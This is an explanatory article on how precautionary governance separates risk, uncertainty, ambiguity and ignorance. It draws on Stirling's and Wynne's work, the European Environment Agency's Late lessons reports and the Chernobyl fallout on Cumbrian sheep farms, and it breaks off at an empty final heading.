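# Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance in precautionary governance

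## Why do writers on precaution separate kinds of not knowing?

Precaution, in the governance of technology, means acting against a possible harm before science has established that the harm is real. Writers on precaution hold that "not knowing" covers several different conditions, and that a regulator who mistakes one for another will choose the wrong method. Someone who bets on a fair die does not know which face will come up, but knows that each of the six has a one in six chance. A regulator deciding whether to approve a new solvent may know from animal tests what dose damages the liver, but have no idea how many people will inhale it or how much. The regulator can name the possible harm but can only guess at its probability. A chemist who vouched for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the stable, non-toxic gases used to cool refrigerators, in 1950 could not have estimated the probability that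 they would damage the ozone layer, because nobody had yet imagined that they could.

The die is an example of *risk*, the solvent of *uncertainty* in the strict sense, and CFCs in 1950 of *ignorance*. The best-known version of this scheme is by Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex. He adds *ambiguity*, where people disagree about which outcomes matter or how to value them, and calls all four *incertitude*. Everyday and official English use "uncertainty" for all four, which makes them easy to confuse.

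### The sum at the centre of risk assessment

Risk analysis became a field of its own from the late 1960s, when, as Hansson recounted in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), public worry about new technologies brought engineers, natural scientists and social scientists together to produce knowledge about risks as exact as they could make it. Its core is a sum. Assessors list the things that could go wrong, estimate for each a probability *p* and an amount of harm *h*, multiply the two, and add up the products:

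risk = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + … + (pₙ × hₙ)

In an invented example, engineers at a chemical plant list two possible accidents. A leak has a chance of 1 in 100 a year and would cost €1 million, while an explosion has a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year and would cost €500 million. The expected loss is €10,000 a year from leaks and €50,000 from explosions, or €60,000 in total, so a safety valve that rules out explosions is worth up to €50,000 a year. If the plant is instead a new type with no accident record, the yearly chance of an explosion could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The total expected loss could then be anywhere from €510,000 to €15,000 a year, and the engineers can no longer tell from the calculation whether to buy the valve. This is uncertainty, and the engineers can see it in the range of results. The calculation gives them no such warning about an accident that nobody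 listed, because that accident adds nothing to the total, just as if someone had shown it to be impossible.

Regulators of chemicals and food follow a more elaborate procedure, which the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) divides into four steps. Assessors identify the hazard (this solvent can damage the liver), characterise it (the dose at which it does so), appraise exposure (how many workers inhale it, and how much), and combine the results into a statement of risk. Where the data are thin, they add safety margins, such as a factor that lowers the acceptable daily intake, and lowers it further when the evidence is poor. These margins protect only against harms identified in the first step, so a hundredfold margin against liver damage would not have protected the ozone layer.

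Risk assessment remains a sound technique, and the dispute is over how widely it applies. *Twelve late lessons* (European Environment Agency, 2001) criticises its overuse but calls it valid and capable of saving lives where assessors know the possible outcomes and can put adequate probabilities on them. *The precautionary principle* (Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold, 2004) sets out a screening procedure for European regulators that would still send a very large number of routine cases to ordinary risk assessment by in-house staff.

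### What "lack of scientific certainty" leaves open

The precautionary principle is the best-known answer to the cases beyond that reach. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the 2001 European Environment Agency volume that includes *Twelve late lessons*, traces it to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("foresight principle") of the German Clean Air Act of 1974. The *Vorsorgeprinzip* came to combine research and monitoring to detect hazards early with action before full proof where the damage could be serious or irreversible. In Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments agreed not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The European Commission's communication of 2000 lets European authorities use the principle when someone has identified a potentially dangerous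 effect and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty.

The phrase about certainty fits both the solvent and the CFCs, but the two cases require different responses. If officials lack exposure data on a solvent, they can commission a survey, set a cautious limit in the meantime, and revise it when the results arrive. If a harm is missing from the list, a better survey of the listed harms will not reveal it. An official who reads the phrase as referring only to missing data can follow the principle faithfully and still approve CFCs.

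The Commission's account leaned towards that first reading. It explained that "scientific uncertainty" usually results from the variables, measurements, samples and models that scientists use and the causal relationships they assume. It also listed disputes over data and gaps in the data. Most of these are ways a study of a named effect can go wrong. The Commission called the issue very complex and referred readers to four forthcoming reports from its own project, on which Stirling had worked.

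Its first condition, that a possible harmful effect has been identified, mattered more. Under that condition, the principle would not have covered CFCs before 1974, when scientists first proposed a mechanism for ozone depletion. The Commission set this condition because it was writing amid trade disputes and wanted to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism, which would be easy if they could ban an import without identifying a possible harm.

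A year later the European Environment Agency, the EU body that supplies environmental information to policymakers, defined precaution differently. In a table meant to clarify the terms, it paired each state of knowledge with a kind of action: risk with "prevention", uncertainty with "precautionary prevention", and ignorance with "precaution", meaning efforts to anticipate surprises and limit their impact. The Agency's term for what the Commission called precaution was therefore "precautionary prevention", and its own central case for precaution was ignorance, which the Commission had left out.

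The Agency dates its examples. It classes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen that asbestos causes, as ignorance before 1959, and asbestos as risk, with known impacts and known probabilities, from 1965. A state of incertitude describes what people know about a substance at a given time, so it can change even if the substance does not.

Writers also disagree about where in the process precaution belongs. The Commission placed it in risk management, when officials decide how to act on a finished scientific assessment. Stirling objected in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016) that this is too late, because precaution concerns how to appraise a threat as much as how to manage it. The objection is strong in the CFC case, because officials cannot be cautious about a hazard that nobody identified in step one.

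The motive was partly political. By 2000 European governments were facing public resistance to genetically modified crops, and had often responded with more research on the hazards already under study. The editors of the 2001 volume thought this research didn't address the public's concerns. They read European and American studies as showing that non-experts could tell uncertainty from ignorance quite well, and that they worried about effects nobody had listed and about who would be in charge when those effects appeared. The evidence is modest, because the American study consisted of focus groups and the European study's lead author, Brian Wynne, was also an editor of the volume. But if this reading is right, more data on listed hazards could not have reassured the public.

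### From Knight to the technology observatory

Stirling credits the strict sense of "uncertainty" to two economists, Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who both published on it in 1921. Knight wanted to explain profit. He observed in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* that champagne makers know roughly what share of their bottles will burst, so they can treat the breakage as an ordinary business cost. A new kind of venture has no record of similar cases from which to compute its odds, so the owner has to rely on judgement and bear the result. Knight called measurable odds "risk" and unmeasurable odds "uncertainty", and argued that profit is the reward for bearing uncertainty. Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, started from logic and argued that some probabilities have no numerical value.

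Many statisticians have never accepted Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, and a person can always state one. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, Stirling quotes the assertion that "it is always possible to obtain a probability". Knight's distinction is also mainly about probabilities. It separates a die, whose odds are known, from a solvent, whose odds of causing harm are not, but it is much less help when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

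Several writers later brought that further worry into technology policy. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is young enough to change easily, and that by the time the harms appear, industries and habits have formed around it and made it hard to change. Michael Smithson, in *Ignorance and Uncertainty* (1989), reversed the usual order by treating uncertainty as a kind of ignorance. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, proposed in 1990 that scientists who advise governments should grade the quality of the knowledge behind each number they supply, down to a border beyond which there is only ignorance. In 1992 Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, added a fourth condition to risk, uncertainty and ignorance. He called it indeterminacy, in which results depend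 on how people and institutions will behave.

Stirling carried these ideas into European policy. In 1998 and 1999 he worked on "Technological Risk and the Management of Uncertainty", a project the Commission had launched through its European Scientific Technology Observatory. Its publications included *On science and Precaution in the Management of Technological Risk* (1999), by Renn, Klinke, Stirling and colleagues. In a 2001 paper with almost the same title, *On science and precaution in the management of technological risk*, Stirling answered the charge that precaution is hostile to science. He argued that risk assessment has trouble dealing with ignorance and with harms that can't be measured on a common scale, and that a precautionary approach to those problems is sound scientific practice.

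### The "Late lessons" reports

The scheme reached its widest policy audience through the European Environment Agency's two collections of hazard histories. David Gee, who worked on emerging issues at the Agency, began the project. The first volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), is subtitled "the precautionary principle 1896–2000"; the first reports of injury from radiation date from 1896. Poul Harremoës, a Danish environmental engineer, chaired the editorial team of seven, which also included Malcolm MacGarvin, Jane Keys, Sofia Guedes Vaz, Stirling and Wynne. The volume's fourteen histories cover fisheries, radiation, benzene, asbestos, polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), CFCs and related gases, the pregnancy drug DES, antibiotics in animal feed, sulphur dioxide, the petrol additive MTBE, pollution of the Great Lakes, the ship paint ingredient tributyltin,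 growth hormones in beef, and mad cow disease (BSE).

The editors asked each author the same four questions. When did the first credible scientific early warning of potential harm appear? What did regulators and others do or fail to do about it, and when? What were the costs and benefits of their action or inaction, and for whom? What can later decision-makers learn? The third question was the hardest, and most authors could not answer it fully because they were technical specialists. Many had also taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole. The Agency disclosed this involvement and defended it, saying it wanted people who already knew the cases thoroughly.

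From the answers the editors distilled twelve lessons:

1. Respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk.
2. Pay for long-term monitoring of health and the environment, and for research into early warnings.
3. Look for blind spots and gaps in scientific knowledge, and work to reduce them.
4. Remove the obstacles that keep disciplines from learning from one another.
5. Make sure that appraisal reflects conditions in the real world.
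6. Examine the claimed benefits as well as the potential risks.
7. Compare alternatives, and favour robust, diverse and adaptable technologies, so that surprises cost less.
8. Draw on lay and local knowledge as well as on specialists.
9. Take account of the assumptions and values of different social groups.
10. Keep regulators independent of interested parties while they gather information and opinion widely.
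11. Remove institutional obstacles to learning and action.
12. Act to reduce harm when there are reasonable grounds for concern, without waiting for endless analysis.

The editors chose cases in which the harm was already well established, so the collection cannot show how often new technologies turn out to be dangerous. They did look for false positives, cases in which governments had acted against a hazard that proved unreal. They invited industry representatives to submit examples and were referred to an American publication with about 25 candidates, but the people who had recommended it did not take up an invitation to supply the strongest half dozen. The scheme of risk, uncertainty and ignorance also came before the histories, which illustrate it better than they confirm it. The Agency describes the observatory project as the "initial framing" of its analysis. It adds that the histories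 gave a chance to test the project's ideas, but two of the people who had developed the scheme were on the team doing the testing.

The European Environment Agency's second and much larger volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), has 750 pages and 20 new case studies, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. Gee served on the editorial team again. Stirling and Wynne did not, though the agency thanked both as continuing sources of ideas, and Funtowicz and Ravetz sat on the advisory board. The volume adds older hazards such as leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke, and covers ongoing disputes over mobile phones, nanotechnology and genetically modified crops. It also opens with an analysis of false positives, which the first volume lacked, and finds them rare compared with false negatives, the real hazards that authorities had treated as safe. A box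 lists the twelve lessons again in the same order.

Ignorance therefore comes first on the list in both volumes. The editors explained in 2001 that every activity in the fourteen histories had undergone some formal or informal risk assessment, but that those responsible had neglected the near certainty that something would fall outside its scope. They conceded that a strategy for dealing with outcomes that are by definition unknown may seem impossible, but argued that people could still have done rather better. Yet they reported in the same chapter that in many of the histories, adequate information about the hazard had existed well before regulators took decisive action. Either it had not reached the right decision-makers early enough, or they had discounted it.

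## How do risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance differ?

Whether a warning that officials discounted counts as a case of ignorance depends on how ignorance is defined. Stirling defines it using two yes-or-no questions about any assessment, which ask whether there is a problem with what we know about the likelihoods and whether there is a problem with what we know about the possible outcomes. The answers can combine in four ways, which he set out in a 2007 article that appeared in Spanish as *Ciencia, precaución y evaluación de riesgos* (Stirling, 2009). The examples in the grid below come from *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal* (Stirling, 2003), a paper for Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization.

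| | No problem with the outcomes | A problem with the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No problem with the likelihoods | Risk: routine floods, transport safety, well-known diseases | Ambiguity: what counts as harm from a genetically modified crop, the effects of energy technologies |
| A problem with the likelihoods | Uncertainty: many carcinogens, floods in a changing climate | Ignorance: CFCs and the ozone hole, BSE, hormone-disrupting chemicals, each before its discovery |

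Let O be the list of possible outcomes, and p the function that gives each outcome its probability. Under risk, O is complete and the evidence supports one p. Under uncertainty, O is complete, but several probability functions fit the evidence. Under ambiguity, people divide the possibilities differently and so have no O in common, or they share an O but value its outcomes differently. Under ignorance, O is missing at least one possible outcome.

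In the grid, "a problem with the outcomes" means that people dispute them in the upper cell, ambiguity, and that some are missing in the lower one, ignorance. Ignorance is therefore more than ambiguity without probabilities. People often disagree over values and also lack probabilities, but that involves no surprise, whereas Stirling's 2003 definition of ignorance includes the prospect that some important factor is unknown. *States of Uncertainty, Risk–Benefit Assessment and Early Clinical Research* avoids the double meaning by treating outcome, likelihood and evaluation as three separate things that a person may fail to know. A dispute over values can then accompany any other gap in knowledge. This is more accurate, but three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, which officials are unlikely to remember.

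### One insecticide in four states

Suppose a company wants to sell a new insecticide for oilseed rape. Records from many thousands of days of spraying show that about 3 workers in 10,000 develop a rash, so the regulator faces a risk. The compound can also seep into wells. Its effects there are known, but how often it reaches them depends on soil, rain and farmers' habits, and estimates of the yearly chance differ by a factor of fifty, so the regulator faces uncertainty. Trials show that spraying kills a fifth of the honeybees in a field. Nobody doubts the figure, but there is ambiguity about what it means, because beekeepers call it serious damage while the company calls it a temporary loss that comes with farming, since colonies recover by the next spring. The regulator also faces ignorance, because the insecticide may have an effect that nobody has thought of. The regulator can't give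 an example, since any effect it could name would be one that somebody had thought of.

Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance each apply to a particular effect of a product rather than to the product as a whole, so the insecticide is in all four states at the same time.

Regulators can agree on the evidence about a product and still disagree about what its assessment should cover. Patrick van Zwanenberg's chapter in *The Politics of Uncertainty* (Scoones and Stirling, 2020) describes such a case from Europe's approval system for genetically engineered crops, involving an oilseed rape that tolerates weedkiller. British regulators accepted that the crop might cross with wild relatives and produce tolerant weeds, which farmers would then have to spray with something else. They set this possibility aside, arguing that the extra spraying would come from the way farmers managed the crop and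 that tolerant weeds were an "agricultural problem" rather than environmental harm. Denmark and Austria objected. Denmark takes its drinking water from the ground and was trying to keep farm chemicals out of it. When the European Commission overruled such objections, several countries eventually banned approved varieties on their own authority.

The same crop also involved uncertainty. Measurements of the pollen that drifted 100 metres from a field varied by a factor of a billion between data sets.

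Van Zwanenberg's example of ignorance is a maize that makes its own insecticide. Early studies for regulators tested the toxin's direct effects on beneficial insects and found no additional harm, so the maize looked like a case of low risk. In the late 1990s, researchers raised caterpillars on the maize and fed them to the larvae of lacewings, predators that farmers like to have in their fields. Many of the lacewing larvae died. The toxin could evidently do harm one step further along the food chain, a route that regulators had not considered, so what had looked like risk had in fact been ignorance. British advisers accepted the finding but argued that larvae in a real field eat a more varied diet and would take in less of the toxin. The case had now become one of uncertainty. Critics noted that advisers almost never raised the same doubt about laboratory studies that found no harm.

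This is a mild case of ignorance, because regulators had listed the death of beneficial insects as a possible outcome from the start and had missed only one route to it. If they had listed "harm to beneficial insects by any route", nothing would have been missing from the list, but still nobody would have known to run the lacewing experiment. The amount of ignorance in a case therefore depends partly on how specifically assessors describe the outcomes.

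Research can therefore enlarge the list as well as shorten it. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* reports Stirling's view that new knowledge often unsettles what people thought they knew. Experience can do the same. In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling writes that nuclear regulators for many years used models that put the chance of a large release of radioactivity from a given reactor below one in a million a year. He calculates that, after Chernobyl and the three meltdowns at Fukushima, the observed rate is worse than one in 4,000. One tsunami caused three of those four meltdowns, so it would be fairer to count two accidents, which halves the rate. Even then, the models were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. But we can't tell from the size of the error whether the modellers misjudged the odds of failures on their list or left a path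 to meltdown off it.

### Can analysis settle ambiguity?

More data might narrow the estimates for the wells, but Stirling holds that no amount of data will settle what to do about the bees. In *Nature* in 2010, he argued that under ambiguity there is "no guarantee, as a matter of logic" that scientific analysis leads to a single policy. His argument draws on the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

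A voting cycle shows the difficulty. Three groups have to choose between the new insecticide, the old one, and a crop rotation in which farmers grow oilseed rape less often to starve the pest. The groups agree on the facts. The old insecticide is weaker and spares bees, but it pollutes wells more than the new one. Rotation keeps the water clean but leaves bees fewer flowers to feed on.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
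|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | New insecticide | Old insecticide | Rotation |
| Beekeepers | Old insecticide | Rotation | New insecticide |
| Water company | Rotation | New insecticide | Old insecticide |

If the farmers, the beekeepers and the water company vote on the options two at a time, each option loses to another by two votes to one. The farmers and the water company vote for the new insecticide over the old one, the farmers and the beekeepers vote for the old one over rotation, and the beekeepers and the water company vote for rotation over the new insecticide. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore determine which option wins.

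Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking can satisfy all of four seemingly modest conditions. The method must work for any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must do the same. The collective order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, no one person's preferences may always prevail over everyone else's.

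Arrow's theorem supports Stirling's 2010 wording, "no guarantee", because that is what Arrow proved. It doesn't support Stirling's stronger claim in 2003 that a single science-based prescription is "a fundamental contradiction in terms". Many disputes have no cycle in them. If the beekeepers swapped their last two choices, for example, the new insecticide would beat both rivals. Analysis can also rule out any option that every group ranks below the same alternative.

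Arrow's proof also uses only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. A cost-benefit analyst would ask how much each group would pay to get its way and add up the sums to get an answer. Stirling replies that nobody has an effective way to compare how strongly different people feel. Many welfare economists would find that too sweeping, because rough comparisons are often possible. His objection to using money is stronger, because anyone who adds the sums must assume that a euro matters as much to a rich farmer as to a poor beekeeper, and no experiment can establish that.

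The theorem has two further limits that matter more for his purposes. It applies to citizens' panels and parliaments as much as to experts, so it gives no reason to prefer deliberation to calculation. It also takes the options as given, whereas Denmark and Britain were arguing about what to count. On this second point, the European Food Safety Authority's handbook, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), is more useful than Arrow's theorem. It accepts that when a question is ill-defined, doubt about the answer is "literally unquantifiable", and tells assessors to define their questions well. That is sensible, but people can still disagree about a clear definition. The British notion of environmental harm clearly excluded tolerant weeds, and the Danes objected to that exclusion.

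A simpler argument still holds, and it doesn't depend on a theorem. People who agree on every fact can rank the options differently because they care about different things, so the facts alone are not enough to choose between their rankings.

As evidence that this happens in practice, Stirling often cites 63 studies that put a money value on the health and environmental damage from eight ways of generating electricity. Many of the studies gave precise figures with little or no margin of error. Yet their results for any one technology spread over several orders of magnitude, and the ranges for different technologies overlapped so much that the studies could support almost any ranking. This is good evidence against trusting one precise study, but weaker evidence of ambiguity, because some of the spread must come from different sites, dates and data. Overlapping ranges also don't prove that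 the rankings changed from study to study. For example, setting a high price on a human life raises the estimated cost of both coal and wind, and may not change their order.

### A method for each state

Stirling advises matching the method to the state of knowledge. He would still use ordinary risk assessment for such things as airline safety statistics, familiar diseases and consumer products in normal use. For uncertainty, he recommends methods that show the range of possible answers, such as scenarios, intervals and sensitivity tests, in which analysts change one assumption at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

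Suppose that the new insecticide would earn farmers in one district an extra €400,000 a year, that a polluted well field would cost €20 million to clean, and that the yearly chance of pollution lies somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. The expected cost is then between €20,000 and €1 million a year. A single "best estimate" from the middle of the range would hide that the decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 1 in 50, the point at which expected cost equals benefit. Officials can also use the range to decide what to measure next. If cleaning the wells would cost only €5 million, the expected cost would be at most €250,000 a year. The benefit would then exceed the expected cost anywhere in the range, so officials would not need a more precise probability to decide.

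If the range won't narrow, Stirling suggests that advisers spell out what follows from different rules of choice. An official who aims at the best possible outcome approves the insecticide. One who guards against the worst refuses it, as does one who wants to minimise regret, meaning the gap between what happens and what the better choice would have brought. Refusing a harmless insecticide forgoes €400,000 in a year, while approving one that pollutes the wells costs a net €19.6 million. A serious weakness of these rules is that they take no account of likelihood, so an official following either of the last two would refuse the insecticide even if the chance of pollution were one in a billion. The rules are much more useful for showing politicians what they are choosing between than for making the choice.

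Stirling's own tool for ambiguity is multicriteria mapping. Participants choose the criteria that matter to them, score each option on each criterion, and weight the criteria by importance. Suppose two advisers agree that the new insecticide scores 90 out of 100 for yield and 20 for bees, while rotation scores 40 and 80. An adviser who puts 70% of the weight on yield gets a total of 69 for the insecticide and 52 for rotation. One who puts 70% on bees gets 41 and 68. A committee under pressure to agree might average the totals, report 55 for the insecticide and 60 for rotation, and narrowly recommend rotation, although neither adviser thinks the options are that close. Multicriteria mapping keeps both results, with the weights that produced them.

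In 1999 Stirling and colleagues, funded by Unilever, used the method with leading British science advisers, who compared six ways of farming: organic, integrated pest management, conventional intensive, and GM crops under three levels of control. The advisers sat on committees that normally presented a single agreed view, but their individual rankings differed widely. Civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", but the minister, Mo Mowlam, was pleased to have the alternatives laid out. The exercise shows that consensus reports can conceal disagreement. There is little evidence here that ministers decide better when they can see it, beyond Stirling's account of one meeting. He also cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations and reasons but still sets one interest rate. This shows that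 open disagreement need not prevent a decision.

The methods for ignorance differ in kind because there is nothing to score or vary. Stirling recommends wider research, monitoring, attention to warning properties such as persistence in the environment, and a preference for technologies that are diverse and easy to reverse.

### The three-state version

The table of terms in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume lists risk, uncertainty and ignorance but not ambiguity. Stirling, who helped edit the volume, traces the four-part version to his 1999 work, so the omission was probably deliberate.

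| State | Methods in Stirling's scheme | The Agency's example and dates | The Agency's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis | Asbestos, from 1965 | Prevention: eliminate exposure to the dust |
| Uncertainty | Scenarios, intervals, sensitivity tests | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in people, from 1969 | Precautionary prevention: reduce or end people's exposure |
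| Ambiguity | Multicriteria mapping, deliberation | None | None |
| Ignorance | Research, monitoring, diversity, reversibility | CFCs before 1974; mesothelioma from asbestos before 1959 | Precaution: look for warning properties, monitor widely, avoid technological monopolies |

The dates are the best part of the Agency's table because they let historians check each label. They also reveal gaps. The table has no label for the state of knowledge about mesothelioma between 1959 and 1965, which should be uncertainty by the table's own definitions. It also has no entry for CFCs after 1974, when they too would have become a case of uncertainty.

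The Agency's scheme does include values. A box on the three states, in the chapter that draws the twelve lessons, mentions them under every heading. The Agency explains that even under risk, subjective assumptions and values shape what people define as being at risk and what balance they strike, and that this applies "more than ever" under uncertainty. The box therefore treats disagreement about values as part of all three states, much as the three-question scheme from clinical research does, and this is arguably more realistic than giving it a separate cell in the table. As a result, however, the table is of no use for a dispute like Denmark's, where more knowledge of impacts and probabilities would not have helped.

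### Two meanings of "ambiguity"

Readers from economics will have found Stirling's use of "ambiguity" odd. In decision theory the word means that the probabilities are unknown, a usage that owes much to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn experiments. *Aging and wisdom*, a review of research on decision-making in later life, gives the standard definition, in which a choice is risky if the objective probability of the outcome is known and ambiguous if it isn't. Weisbach's *Legal Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* treats "Knightian uncertainty", "deep uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as synonyms. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that some medical writers do the same.

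Economists use "ambiguity" for what Stirling calls uncertainty, the lower left cell of the grid. They have no single word for what he calls ambiguity, the upper right cell, and would usually speak of people with different preferences. An economist who reports "ambiguity" about the insecticide is therefore asking for better data or a cautious decision rule, while a reader of Stirling would think that the interested groups need to be heard. Here "ambiguity" always has Stirling's meaning.

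### Blurred edges

A more basic complaint is that the boundaries between the cells are unclear. Fifty years of flood records give a sounder basis for probabilities than ten years do, but there is no particular number of years at which uncertainty becomes risk. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* calls that boundary "fuzzy" and questions whether the two should be separate categories.

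Stirling conceded in 2016 that the scheme is a heuristic, not a taxonomy. The four states are aspects of incomplete knowledge that typically occur together, and their names are secondary. He wants to stop regulators from treating everything as risk and leaving the other three states unnamed. In a borderline case, such as ten years of flood records, nobody has to choose between risk and uncertainty, because they can say that there is some of each.

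It fits less well with his claim that the methods of risk assessment don't apply under the other three conditions. If every product involves a little ignorance, that claim would rule out risk assessment everywhere, including for the airline statistics where he recommends it. The two positions are compatible if officials choose methods separately for each effect. They would then calculate the odds of a rash, use a range for the wells, set out the rival views on the bees, and reserve some money to monitor for effects that aren't on the list.

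## How do institutions produce and hide ignorance?

Brian Wynne thought that assessors produce ignorance in the course of producing knowledge, because they have to choose which questions to ask, and each choice leaves other questions out. An official who assesses each of a product's known effects, and then sets aside money to monitor for others, is instead treating ignorance as whatever remains when the assessment is finished.

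In *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, Wynne (1992) distinguished indeterminacy from risk, uncertainty and ignorance, which he defined much as Stirling later did. Stirling's grid has no cell for indeterminacy. It covers scientific findings that hold only under certain conditions, which their users tend to forget, as well as results that depend on human behaviour. Wynne (2019) restated the scheme in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, adding ambiguity and crediting Stirling with improving on the original.

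An invented example shows how indeterminacy differs from uncertainty. Engineers test a new underground petrol tank and find that 1 in 1,000 leaks in a year when careful crews install it. At petrol stations, the rate also depends on whether contractors hurry the job, whether owners check their gauges and whether anyone inspects the tanks. It may also depend on the assessment itself, because a government that hears the tanks are safe may cut inspections, and contractors may then take less care. The rate is indeterminate before approval because it depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet. Once the tanks are in the ground, a statistician could fairly treat the rate as only uncertain, because a survey could measure it.

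Wynne also objected to ranking the conditions on one scale from risk (good) to ignorance (bad). Even a precise finding can involve a lot of ignorance if people rely on it somewhere unlike the place where scientists obtained it. The amount of ignorance depends on how far beyond its original setting people apply a finding, as well as on how good the finding is.

### Caesium on the Cumbrian fells

Wynne's best evidence came from sheep farming. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. He described the aftermath in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, another paper from 1992, drawing on long interviews with the farmers.

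Scientists and ministers at first dismissed the fallout as negligible. On 20 June the agriculture minister suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists predicted that the ban would last about three weeks. Farmers could accept that, since few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. After three weeks, however, the government extended the ban indefinitely. More than 4,000 British farms were then under restriction. In Cumbria, officials reduced the number of restricted farms from about 500 to 150 within three months, but those 150 were still restricted when Wynne published his study. Britain's Food Standards Agency did not lift the last controls on sheep until June 2012, almost 26 years after the ban began.

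The scientists had taken their model from alkaline clay soils. Clay binds caesium chemically, so plants can't take it up. On those soils, a lamb would eat the caesium that had landed on the grass, excrete it, and then eat clean grass. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so roots drew it back into the grass and the lambs ate it again.

As an invented example, suppose that a lamb loses half its caesium every ten days and starts at four times the legal limit. On clean grass it falls to the limit in twenty days, close to the official three weeks. Now suppose that the grass still contains enough caesium to keep a lamb at twice the limit. After twenty days the lamb is at two and a half times the limit, and it will stay above twice the limit until the grass becomes cleaner. The scientists could therefore be right about how fast lambs lose caesium and still be wrong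 by decades about how long the ban would last.

Scientists had studied the physical properties of peaty soils, such as erosion and how deep things wash down, but not chemical mobility. They took about two years to find the mistake, and meanwhile they went on advising farmers to keep their lambs because levels would soon drop. Some farmers who took this advice lost their compensation because they hadn't sold within the set period.

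The farmers knew things about hill farming that the scientists needed. Officials suggested keeping lambs a little longer on the cleaner valley pastures. This would have reduced the lambs' caesium levels, but valley grass is scarce, and one farmer said a full flock would turn it into a desert within days. Scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on test plots and fenced sheep in to compare the results. Farmers warned that fell sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition in a pen, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

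The soil mistake doesn't fit easily into Stirling's grid. Anyone could have imagined sheep staying radioactive for more than three weeks, so the outcome wasn't missing from the list. The scientists also believed they had a sound basis for their forecast, and would have called the case a risk. Wynne's idea of indeterminacy explains the error better. If asked whether they knew the outcomes and probabilities, the scientists would have said yes, but asking what soil their model came from might have exposed the problem. The idea is less helpful for predicting such errors, because every finding comes from particular conditions, most differences between hillsides don't matter, and Wynne gives no rule for identifying the ones that do.

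### Did Wynne overrate the farmers?

The Cumbrian study became a standard example of lay people knowing something that experts didn't, and several critics thought Wynne had romanticised them. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, Wynne (2008) replied to the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, the philosopher Martin Kusch and others. He denied ever having said that the public knows better than scientists. He had claimed that people "know better than you think they do" and that they know some relevant things better than scientists. He also thought his critics had merged two questions. In his view, whether caesium binds to peat is a matter for specialists, but every citizen may speak on what the public issue is, and so on which questions deserve an answer.

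Another critic, Darrin Durant, thought Wynne had portrayed self-questioning as something the public does naturally and scientists naturally fail to do. Wynne answered that the difference comes from power, because people who depend on an institution have to think about their own position, while people who speak for it can avoid doing so. This is plausible, but it should be tested on scientists who lack power and farmers who have it.

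The farmers' own record is mixed. Many of them suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear reprocessing complex, where a 1957 reactor fire had spread fallout over much the same hills. Government scientists responded with an isotope test. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so older fallout contains relatively little of it. Wynne reports that the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical Sellafield material. The scientists said the test cleared Sellafield. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers who said that some of it had been there before were right. But some also believed that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers had caused the hot spots where it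 met the fells. Wynne calls this idea apparently unfounded, although scientists did recognise that low cloud can deposit isotopes directly on hillsides.

The European Environment Agency found the same mixture in its case histories. Workers noticed the illnesses that asbestos and PCBs caused before regulators took them seriously. But asbestos workers also took the healthy pensioners at the firm's Christmas party as proof that the dust was harmless, overlooking those who had died. The Agency's editors called this the "pensioners' party fallacy" and wanted lay knowledge scrutinised as closely as expert knowledge.

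These examples suggest a limit to local knowledge that Wynne doesn't identify. The farmers were most reliable about grass and sheep, where they were the specialists and mistakes show within days. Local people do worse when the harm is invisible or takes thirty years to appear, as with many of the hazards that precaution is meant for. Regulators who consult them will often learn how a technology is used, but shouldn't expect to learn that it is safe.

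### "Which unknowns?"

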